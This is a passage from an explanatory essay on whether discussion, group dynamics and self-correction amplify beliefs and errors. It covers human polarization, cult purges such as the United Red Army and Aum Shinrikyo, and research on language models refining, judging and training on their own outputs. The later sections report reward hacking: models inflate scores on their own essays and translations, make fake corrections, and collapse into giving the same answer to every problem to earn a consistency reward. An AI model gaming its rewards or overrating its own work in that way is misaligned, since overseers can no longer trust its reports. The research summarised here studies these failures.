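*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines discussion among language models, using a popular method in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In the paper's mathematical model, a participant's expected chance of being right stays the same from round to round, so debate by itself neither corrects nor amplifies mistakes on average, though a particular debate can do either. The paper's experiments were consistent with this, as a simple majority vote on the first answers produced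 most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate.

Groups of models can develop preferences that their members don't have individually. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a list, rewarding them if their choices matched. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, but whole groups settled on a single name. Some names won much more often than others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. This wasn't an error, since no name was more correct than another, but testing one agent may not reveal which preference a group will develop.

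Political simulations come closer to the human experiments. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), thousands of agents discussed politics and formed their own social network. They sorted themselves into like-minded clusters, and their opinions polarized. But in the earlier *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2024), agents playing people with various beliefs about questions such as climate change tended to converge on the scientific consensus. They split into camps only when the prompt told them to favour information that confirmed their beliefs.

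The difference fits the view that the outcome depends on the judge. Models that lean towards accurate answers move a conversation towards accuracy, and instructions to be biased counteract this. The implications for people are less clear, because language models are trained on a lot of text about echo chambers and may be imitating them.

### One discussion or many

Sunstein imagines a group of women who worry about the "tyranny of feminism" and meet every two weeks. He expects them to become very conservative about gender. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the researchers (Stoner, Moscovici and Zavalloni, or the Colorado group) brought the same groups back repeatedly. In some experiments on risk, the shift was still there two to six weeks later.

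Sunstein reports that groups which start further from the middle tend to shift more, as they would if the gain were above 1. This is some evidence of growth, but it is indirect, because it compares different groups at one moment, and a group that starts further out may simply have more arguments on its side. Two experiments also found the opposite. In Moscovici and Zavalloni's, the milder attitude, towards Americans, moved further than the attitude towards de Gaulle. When Myers and Bishop had students discuss race in 1970, the more prejudiced groups went from −1.10 to −3.01 on a scale from −9 to +9, while the less prejudiced groups started further out and went only from 2.94 to 3.41.

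In Colorado, one discussion multiplied the gap between the cities by about 1.36. If a second discussion multiplied it by the same factor, the gap would grow from 6.24 to about 8.5. A third would take it past 9, the largest gap the scale allows, so either the factor would have to fall or the scale could not capture the full change.

It might well fall sooner. The spread within groups shrank to 59 percent of its original size, which left fewer dissenters to win over and probably fewer unfamiliar arguments. If each later shift shrank in the same proportion, the gap would reach only about 7.2 after a second discussion and level off near 8.6. A second discussion with the same ten groups would have begun to distinguish these possibilities. Over a longer period, a real group would also gain and lose members, and those who leave may differ from those who stay.

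## Do sects and radical movements purify themselves into extremity?

A group can become more extreme without anyone in it changing their mind if its moderates leave. It can also make demands that only committed people will put up with, or its members can compete to look pure or enforce rules they privately doubt. Any of these processes could make a group look more fanatical every year, but they differ in whether anyone's beliefs change and in what makes the process stop.

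### When the moderates leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that people unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that those who leave first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) applied a similar idea to cults. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average speed of the rest. Similarly, after a scandal or a failed prophecy, a cult's most sceptical members probably leave first, and those who stay then hear fewer objections.

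One of Yudkowsky's examples is the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. When her followers learned about her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many sided with Branden, and those who stayed with Rand tended to be her strongest believers. Yudkowsky suggests this may be why the organisation that carries on her work is reportedly more fanatical than the original circle, but he offers no measurements.

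Suppose a group has ten members, with commitment scores from 1 to 10, and anyone more than 3 points below the average leaves.

1. The average is 5.5, so the members at 1 and 2 leave.
2. The average of the other eight is 6.5, so the member at 3 leaves.
3. The average of the remaining seven is 7. The member at 4 is exactly 3 points below it and stays, so the process stops.

The average has risen by 1.5, though nobody has changed their mind. As in the breeding examples, selection has also used up some of the spread, which falls from 2.9 to 2. A less comfortable group for moderates would end up smaller and purer:

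| Members leave if they are below the average by more than | Members at the end | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |

However intolerant the group is, departures alone can't push its average above 10, where its most committed member started. Discussion could also prevent the departures. If all ten members first moved halfway towards the average, the least committed would be at 3.25 and nobody would leave. And if the zealots were the ones who found the group intolerable and left, the average would fall from 5.5 to 4 by the same arithmetic.

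Departures can explain a change in a group only if enough people left. The forum post *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* discusses a polygamist Mormon sect whose imprisoned leader, Warren Jeffs, had reportedly banned sex until his prison walls crumbled. Only about 1 percent of the members had left. Even if all of them had scored 1 for extremity in a group with an average of 5.5, their departure would have raised the average by less than 0.05, so something else must have hardened the sect.

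### Strict rules, competition and pretence

Strict rules can keep half-committed people from joining. In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that churches suffer from members who enjoy the company and contribute little. A ban on alcohol or a requirement to wear odd clothing puts such people off. Such rules also make it harder for the remaining members to spend their evenings elsewhere, so they take a larger part in the church. Screening explains why a strict church's members are unusually committed, but they become more so only if the church keeps raising its demands, and a church can keep the same rules for a century.

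Competition can raise a group's standards without anyone deciding to raise them. Suppose members fast five days a month, and each tries to fast a tenth longer than the previous month's average. If they succeed, after ten months they will be fasting about 13 days a month. This monthly gain of 1.1 can take the whole group past the point where its most zealous member began. The increase stops when people can't keep up, or when they no longer care who looks holiest.

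People may also enforce a rule they wish did not exist. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described Soviet citizens who publicly supported the regime partly because they feared being denounced by neighbours who were also pretending. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) explains why such people enforce a rule as well as obey it. Zealots despise anyone who obeys only to fit in, so doubters have a reason to prove their sincerity, and scolding someone else is an easy way to do it. The paper cites a 1932 study of a religious community whose members publicly endorsed rules against gambling, smoking and drinking but broke them in private.

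Centola and colleagues built a computer model in which a few fanatics always obey a norm and everyone else privately opposes it. A doubter obeys when

share of neighbours pushing for the norm − share pushing against it > strength of the doubter's conviction.

Suppose the doubter's conviction is 0.3, and three of eight neighbours are fanatics who push for the norm. If nobody pushes against it, the pressure is 3/8, or 0.375, and the doubter gives in. Enough pressure can also make doubters push others to obey, which is how the norm spreads. But if the doubter could see all 1,000 people, the same three fanatics would produce a pressure of only 0.003. In the simulations, an unpopular norm never took over when everyone could see everyone else, though it could when people saw only their neighbours. Adding links between distant people made a takeover less likely. Surprisingly, adding fanatics did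 too.

Laboratory experiments have produced false enforcement too. Willer (2009) describes one in which people who had gone along with a group's judgment of some wines then publicly criticised the one taster who disagreed. In another, observers thought that people who enforced a norm really believed in it. Each person who enforces a norm out of fear therefore gives the others more reason to be afraid. Kuran noted that this kind of support can collapse quickly once a few people say what they think and others follow.

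### The United Red Army

In the winter of 1971–72, a small revolutionary group called the United Red Army killed twelve of its own members in the Japanese Alps. The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff, in a chapter of Lebra's *Japanese Social Organization* (1992), reconstructed what happened from survivors' books, trial records and prison interviews.

Two underground student groups, the Red Army and the Revolutionary Left, had merged. The Red Army had money from robberies but needed weapons, while the Revolutionary Left had guns but little to live on. Probably few moderates were left in either group. In Neojaponisme's *Dr. Patricia Steinhoff 3*, a 2007 interview, Steinhoff says that police arrested 53 Red Army members in a single raid in 1969, and that the younger people who replace arrested leaders in such movements are often more radical. Leaving was already dangerous, since according to *Terror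 in Japan*, the Revolutionary Left had killed two members who fled its first mountain base in August 1971.

The purge grew out of a joint training session in December, where Nagata Hiroko, who led the Revolutionary Left, criticised a Red Army woman called Toyama Mieko for being too feminine. Mori Tsuneo, the head of the merged group, turned this sort of criticism into a programme he called communization, in which members would confess their bourgeois attitudes to the group and overcome them. He never explained what counted as overcoming them, but anyone he told to do this had to stay in the camp until they succeeded. Most members were enthusiastic and expected to succeed easily.

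Over the next few weeks, the demands grew:

1. Mori ordered three members to reflect on their failings during extra rifle practice.
2. He told two others, Kato Yoshitaka and Kojima Kazuko, to write self-criticisms. When their progress disappointed him, he made them kneel and go without food.
3. Kojima accused Kato of molesting her, and Mori had the group beat them both. They confessed to more than before, which convinced him that beatings worked.
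4. Some members hung back. Nagata urged them to join in, and Mori then declared that beating others was an essential part of each member's own communization.
5. On New Year's Eve, Ozaki Atsuo died after the group had tied him to a post and beaten him repeatedly. Mori announced that Ozaki had died of "defeatism," from the shock of realising that he couldn't transform himself.

Steinhoff thinks the group might have pulled back if it had found no satisfactory explanation for Ozaki's death. Everyone present had beaten him, so Mori's explanation meant none of them had to think of themselves as murderers. It also meant that a death no longer counted as evidence against the method, and eleven more people died.

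The departure of moderates can't explain this escalation, because suspects weren't allowed to leave and the later victims included strong, long-standing members. Competition explains more of it. Nagata told Steinhoff that she supported whatever Mori proposed because she was ashamed that her followers might look less revolutionary than his. New arrivals had to catch up with people who were already violent. When Toyama told a meeting that she wanted to be a revolutionary but didn't want to die, Mori took this as a sign of failure. Nagata asked Toyama whether burying Kojima, who was already dead, would help her overcome her fear. Toyama eagerly agreed, and during the burial she began hitting the corpse.

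False enforcement was probably common too. Members who showed doubt risked becoming the next victim, and objections sometimes made the doctrine stricter. After the third death, a senior Red Army member, Yamada Takashi, angrily told Mori that confronting people with death didn't seem to turn them into revolutionaries. Mori replied that a true revolutionary's spirit could overcome any physical limit, and Yamada gave way. From then on, members also had to show that they weren't afraid of dying.

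The evidence for private doubt comes mostly from survivors, who had good reason to remember having doubts once they were facing trial. Members' behaviour at the time gives these accounts some support. Those whom Mori sent on errands during the purge nearly always came back, but after he and Nagata left for Tokyo in early February, people began to slip away. The police were also getting closer, so fear of arrest may have contributed.

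The purge doesn't match Centola and colleagues' model very well, since everyone in the cabin could see everyone else. Macy stresses that false enforcement can arise without orders from above, but in the cabin a leader whom nearly everyone accepted gave plenty of orders.

Steinhoff attributes part of the disaster to habits of Japanese groups, such as deference to leaders and indirect ways of disagreeing. Her chapter concludes that such a purge could have happened anywhere, and that Japanese customs made this one harder to stop. In the interview she goes further and says that Americans would have left. But in 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in Guyana after drinking cyanide, and Willer describes a single dissenter, Christine Miller, who challenged him in front of the congregation.

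### Aum Shinrikyo

Screening and competition are easier to see in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing twelve people and injuring as many as 5,000. *The Replication and Excess of Disciplinary Power in Sekigun and Aum Shinrikyo* (Eate, 2008) compares Aum with the Red Army. From 1986, Aum's leader, Asahara Shoko, distinguished between lay members and renunciants, who gave up their possessions and families to live in a commune. Only renunciants could hope for full spiritual liberation, and Asahara eventually dismissed the lay members as "guests."

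Renunciants then rose through ranks marked by the color of their robes. Novices wore orange, the two highest ranks below Asahara wore red and green, and only he wore purple. To move up, members described what they had seen while meditating, and Asahara decided whether they had reached a new stage. When a member named Masutani Hajime mentioned his doubts, others told him the doubts came from his own uncleanliness. A group that treats every doubt as a symptom of the doubter's impurity can't use doubts to find mistakes in its teaching.

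The training became dangerous. In 1988, a member, Majima Terayuki, died of shock after the group repeatedly hung him upside down and put him in very cold water. Aum later murdered some of its public opponents.

Mori's vagueness made the Red Army's purge worse, since nobody knew what would satisfy him. Aum's stages were much clearer, and people still died. But Eate chose two groups that had killed their own members, so the comparison can't show that ranks and renunciation lead to killing. Many monasteries have novices, special robes and nighttime hardships, and hardly any of them attack the public.

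### What happened when the flying saucers didn't come

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that cults often become more fanatical after a major shock. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter of a small group near Chicago. The group's leader, Dorothy Martin, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers.

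When no saucers arrived, Martin produced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the most committed members kept their faith and began to seek publicity and converts, which they had mostly avoided before. Festinger and his co-authors attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something else a person knows. Winning converts would reassure members that they had been right.

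In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared this account with the researchers' recently unsealed archival notes and with what the believers said elsewhere. Martin's group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Her follower Charles Laughead had announced the prophecy in a magazine, and the group had planned a book. According to one set of notes, Martin said that her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits. In 1955, she told the editor of another magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. The group broke up, and 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prophecy.

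The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry." On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first attempt to explain it and left the house. She wrote the message about the flood being called off only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin had also taken the mysterious arrival of two other observers as independent confirmation of her beliefs. Her mistake resembles that of the jurors who had all read the same article, except that the observers' arrival was not evidence at all.

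Kelly's argument has some gaps. Kelly accepts that members kept believing for a few days, and found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. The later silence about the prophecy could reflect embarrassment as well as lost belief. Martin and the Laugheads also continued to believe in messages from aliens, so their wider outlook survived. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings overturn the older work. Even so, the original researchers interfered too much for the group to serve as evidence that failed prophecies make believers more fervent.

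Kelly points out that later studies mostly found the opposite. Some Pentecostals who expected an apocalypse in the early 1960s didn't start seeking converts when it failed to happen. A Baha'i group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after a failed prediction. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced members' efforts to win converts, although the movement survived.

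Influential reviews in 1985 and 1999 concluded that religious groups usually or often survive such failures. Kelly argues that the reviews reached this conclusion partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study. In a separate paper, Kelly re-examined five supposed survivors from the 1985 review. Two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost a large part of its membership, and nobody could establish what had happened to a fourth.

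### Sects that mellow or dissolve

Many sects become more moderate as they age. In *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929), the theologian H. Richard Niebuhr argued that a sect rarely lasts beyond its first generation in its original form, because the founders' children are born into the demanding life their parents chose. Members who work hard and spend little also tend to grow richer, which gives them more reason to want their neighbours' respect. The early Quakers interrupted church services and went to prison for their beliefs, but within about a century some of their descendants were respected bankers.

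Later sociologists thought Niebuhr had made this sound too inevitable. Bryan Wilson argued in 1959 that some sects stay strict for generations, for example by testing new members or keeping apart from the rest of society. The Amish have stayed strict for more than three hundred years. This looks more like persistence than amplification, because their rules have remained demanding without an endless competition to make them harsher.

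A split can make one group more moderate and another more extreme even if nobody changes their mind. After the main Mormon church gave up polygamy, some of those who refused to give it up formed the sect that Jeffs later led. Their departure left the main church with fewer supporters of polygamy, and the new sect had hardly any opponents of it. A researcher who studied only one of the groups would see either purification in the sect or moderation in the church.

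The cases that people study are also unusual. The United Red Army and Aum are famous because they killed people, while small groups that soon break up over ordinary disputes are rarely written about. To find out how often groups purify themselves into extremity, researchers would have to select groups at their founding, follow all of them, and interview the people who left as well as those who stayed. Many would probably resemble the flying saucer clubs of the 1950s. Kelly quotes a historian who found that some of these clubs lasted only a few months, troubled by personality conflicts, disagreements about saucers and resentment of the pecking order.

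## Can a language model catch its own errors?

In self-refinement, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answer, with no separate critic and no change to its weights. Whether this helps depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones.

### Answer, criticise, rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the basic loop:

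1. The model answers a request.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, criticises the answer.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model reports nothing left to fix or reaches a limit, which was four rounds in these experiments.

Some later versions also have the model score each rewrite, and keep it only if the score went up.

In one example, a model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. It then criticises the program as slow, suggests the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it. Across seven tasks, this loop of criticism and revision raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average. The first round helped most. When the models had to write a sentence containing a long list of words, their average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after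 two and 49.7 after three.

Maths was the exception, as GPT-4's score on school word problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

Some of the other gains may have come from poor first prompts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the word-list task but put the fuller instructions from the criticism step into the first prompt. The first attempt then scored 81.8, and self-refinement lowered the score to 75.1.

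### Fixing and spoiling

Huang and colleagues also asked models to review their reasoning without any help. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After 1 review | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
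| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

This looks like amplification, but it probably isn't. Suppose each review fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. If *e* is the share of wrong answers, then

next error = *e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*s* = (1 − *f* − *s*)*e* + *s*.

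This is the loop formula again, with a gain of 1 − *f* − *s* and a new error of *s* per round. The gain can't exceed 1, so old mistakes don't cause new ones. Accuracy falls because the model keeps spoiling right answers, and it levels off when the share of wrong answers reaches *s*/(*f* + *s*). If reviews fix 30 percent of wrong answers and spoil 5 percent of right ones, that share is about 14 percent, so a model that starts with 40 percent wrong will improve and one that starts with 5 percent wrong will get worse.

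A careless review therefore lowers the scores of good models the most. GPT-4 could have gained at most 4.5 points on GSM8K by fixing every mistake, but it would have lost 4.8 by changing one in 20 of its right answers to wrong ones. The actual rates at which a model fixes and introduces mistakes may also change between rounds, since mistakes that survive one review are probably harder to spot.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues noticed that these studies decided when to stop by checking against the true answers, which aren't available when someone needs the model to find them. Stopping at a right answer keeps the model from changing it to a wrong one, so *s* is zero and accuracy can only rise. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy went from 95.5% to 97.5%.

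### When checking is easier than answering

Suppose a model has to find two factors of 8,633. It would need 24 attempts to reach 89 if it tried the prime numbers in order, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model that is bad at factoring can still reject its own wrong guesses, as long as it can multiply. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generation–verification gap.

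Rereading gives a language model little or no help in catching its own errors of taste. A model that writes florid prose because it rates florid prose highly will probably rate it highly again on a second reading. Rereading also doesn't help when the model relies on the same false belief to write and to check. If training has left a model believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, rereading the sentence won't expose the mistake, but checking an atlas would.

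Some slips in a chain of mathematical reasoning are obvious on a second look. But a language model may have to solve the problem again to find a wrong assumption, and it has the same chance of making that assumption the second time.

### Does the critic share the writer's blind spots?

A model might miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has learned to continue from its own words without checking them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement appears in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues.

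Tsui defined the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is its own to its accuracy when the error is the user's. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors when they are the user's but only 28 when they are its own, the blind spot is 65 percent. The average for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this average by 89.3 percent, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to without the added word. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models also corrected more errors when the text labelled them as a tool's output.

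Planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Attributing real errors to the user therefore helps models catch only a small share of them. The models may not have known the right answer for the rest.

The conversation that the writer and critic share can matter as much as their weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays for five rounds, using its own scores and comments. Its scores rose, while ratings from human readers levelled off and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation improved according to both the model and the readers, but the readers saw little improvement in depth, detail and style after the first round, and sometimes a decline.

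A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier discussion, gave scores close to those of human readers. When the writer and critic saw different amounts of the earlier discussion, the gap between the model's scores and the readers' became too small to distinguish from chance. So the same weights don't always inflate scores. Pan and colleagues suspect that sharing the same history leads the writer and critic to misread the marking scheme in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and readers' ratings of its later essays rose.

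### How self-bias changes over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own work. They subtracted an outside score from the model's score for the same output and averaged the differences. They also measured whether the differences were lopsided, since a few large overestimates can cancel many small underestimates in the average.

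The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2, Mixtral and DeepSeek on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. They also tested some of these models on maths and on writing sentences from lists of words. A perfect translation scored 0 and the worst −25. The outside score usually came from a program that compared each translation with a reference translation, and one graduate student marked a smaller sample by hand.

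The student scored GPT-4's Yoruba translations at −15.0 before refinement and −15.1 after ten rounds, while GPT-4's own score for them rose from −6.9 to −0.5. Its self-bias, the gap between the two scores, therefore rose from 8.1 to 14.6 even though the quality of the translations barely changed. Gemini's self-bias rose from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's rose only from 19.6 to 21.9, but GPT-3.5 had rated its first translations almost perfect, so its own scores had little room to rise.

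GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. Its first version described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Over two rewrites, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently," but kept the rats and the reversed meaning. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

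Some of this growth could occur without any favouritism. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher, so it tended to keep rewrites that the model had overrated. Even a judge with purely random errors would overrate its picks. Another test by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, but its pick from 32 translations by 20.9.

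Style also seems to matter. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but each model overrated its own paraphrases more than the originals, which GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated.

Self-refinement made the translations more fluent and raised the share of GPT-3.5's sentences that included every required word from about 2 percent to about 20 percent by the fifth round. But GPT-3.5's estimate of its own progress rose much faster.

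Larger models were less prone to self-bias. LLaMA2 with 70 billion parameters stopped inflating its scores after about five rounds, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion continued. Accurate outside feedback helped more because it improved the translations themselves. A separate program gave the models the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. With this feedback, GPT-4 changed "rats" to "mice" and corrected the reversed meaning in the diabetes translation, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. However, the program had access to the reference translation, so this is a best case for outside feedback.

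### What reasoning models have learned

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they are trained on far more examples of self-correction than the models of 2023 were. Tsui found that typical examples in ordinary fine-tuning data contained no words such as "Wait" or "However," while those in two large collections written by reasoning models contained between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

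Language models do correct some of their own errors, but most of the useful corrections come before the first complete answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of individual steps and 6.1 checks of the whole answer per reasoning trace. When a model corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. *FoE* (2026) found that 67.1 percent of attempted corrections within the first solution were genuine. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were more common than genuine corrections.

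Checking a finished answer helped much less. *First Try Matters* (2025) averaged results over eight reasoning models and found that reflection after the first answer took up between 17 and 48 percent of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five fixes were to formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found the same thing in exploratory tests of two larger models. One model's score on a general-knowledge exam rose by 27.5 points after review, but wherever its answers before and after review were both readable, their content was the same.

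A final check may look weak partly because earlier checks have removed the easy mistakes. Mistakes at the start are also hard to recover from. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer, although hard problems would tend to produce both errors.

Models do better when they can test their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They identified each agent's first complete solution, checked whether it was right, and followed what the agent did next. Nearly every agent checked its work every time without being told to, and average accuracy rose from 32 percent for the first solution to 57 percent for the last.

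In one case, an agent wrote a proof that the order of addition doesn't matter and ran it through a proof checker, which rejected line 13. The agent worked out what was wrong, rewrote the step, and the proof passed. The evidence of a mistake came from outside the agent, so fixing it took a different skill from finding it by rereading.

The agents detected only 61 percent of their wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of those they detected. When an agent's check found no problem, the solution was right only 52 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 detected 50 percent of its errors, compared with 70 percent for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, probably because GPT-5.5's remaining errors were subtler. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75 percent of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24 percent. An agent that writes its own tests may also leave out any case it overlooked when writing the solution.

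### When reasoning hardens a view

An ideal Bayesian can't predict the direction in which further thought will move their confidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. They measured a model's confidence in a claim before and after steps of reasoning, over many questions, and fitted the line

change in confidence = *M* × starting confidence + a constant.

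An ideal reasoner would have an *M* of 0. If *M* is 0.1, two claims that start 0.50 apart in confidence end up 0.55 apart after one step. The gain is therefore 1 + *M*, and a positive *M* means that reasoning widens the model's initial differences in confidence.

When models reasoned step by step, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept academic papers, and 0.103 for contested opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. If a gain of 1.103 held for five steps, it would multiply the initial differences by about 1.6. Asking models to think critically barely lowered the average *M*, from 0.075 to 0.072.

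A second model estimated the confidence from the text, which adds some noise. But random errors in the starting estimate would push *M* below zero, so they can't explain the result. Forecasts also tended to be less accurate in setups with an *M* further from zero, which is evidence against the idea that the models merely began too cautiously and became suitably confident as they reasoned.

This is the closest evidence in the section to true amplification of a belief, and it was strongest on questions of value, which have no answer key. However, it comes from models such as GPT-4o, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. Because He and colleagues had not systematically studied reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, later reasoning models may behave differently.

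### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also use a model's judgments to change its weights, as Zhang and colleagues did in SIGMA. Yuan and colleagues had proposed a similar method, self-rewarding training, in 2024. If the model overrates its picks, as LLaMA2 did, the next model trains on errors that the previous one rated as good.

A simpler way for a model to judge its own answers is by majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 answers to each maths problem. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it, without using the true answers.

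At its peak, the model's accuracy on new competition problems was about double its starting level. On two of three training sets, the model did as well as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a larger and harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This still earned full reward, because the reward depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other.

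*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example. A smaller Qwen model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward both times.

On a single problem, training a model on its own majority vote makes the answer it already gives most often even more frequent. If 40 percent of its answers are right and 25 percent share the same mistake, the right answer becomes more common, but if the figures are reversed, the mistake does. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the model eventually gives only the answer that was most likely at the start, whether or not it is right. This alone could produce large early gains in accuracy, because single answers become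 as accurate as a majority vote.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training can correct some errors that majority voting misses. They tested a model on 134 hard problems it had never trained on, and its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

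The proposed explanation is that every problem in a batch changes the same weights. Wrong votes on unrelated problems push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while right votes push in a common direction. In a test of this, flipping 20 percent of the true labels at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At about 30 percent, the similarity was −0.13, so training would have pushed the weights slightly the wrong way. Majority voting should therefore fail on widespread misconceptions, even if they are rare compared with ordinary slips.

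Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 26.2 points with true labels and 23.7 with majority votes. The gap was larger for the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers, which rose by 9.9 points with true labels but only 2.6 with majority votes. Majority-vote training had mostly made the model better at giving, in a single attempt, the answer it would already have chosen by vote.

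These runs were too short to show the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. But errors from successive updates built up slightly faster than random errors would, which hints at how the collapse might begin. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so its errors don't cancel out.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems, by stopping when accuracy peaked on a small set with true answers, or by taking the votes from the original model instead of the changing one. The last method kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, but Wilson and colleagues found a possible drawback. Votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the useful update.

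## Do a model's traits strengthen when it is trained on its own outputs?

Suppose a language model is slightly too optimistic, and its developers train the next model on its answers. If each new model is a little more optimistic than the last, a mild tendency could become extreme within a few generations without anyone intending it, whereas faithful copying would only preserve it. In the broadest set of experiments so far, plain copying mostly left traits about the same or weakened them, while training that favoured a model's newest answers over older ones often strengthened them.

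### A rightward drift in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on 1,518 American news articles drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article, and the next generation was trained on those versions. A separate program trained to recognise political slant labelled the results.

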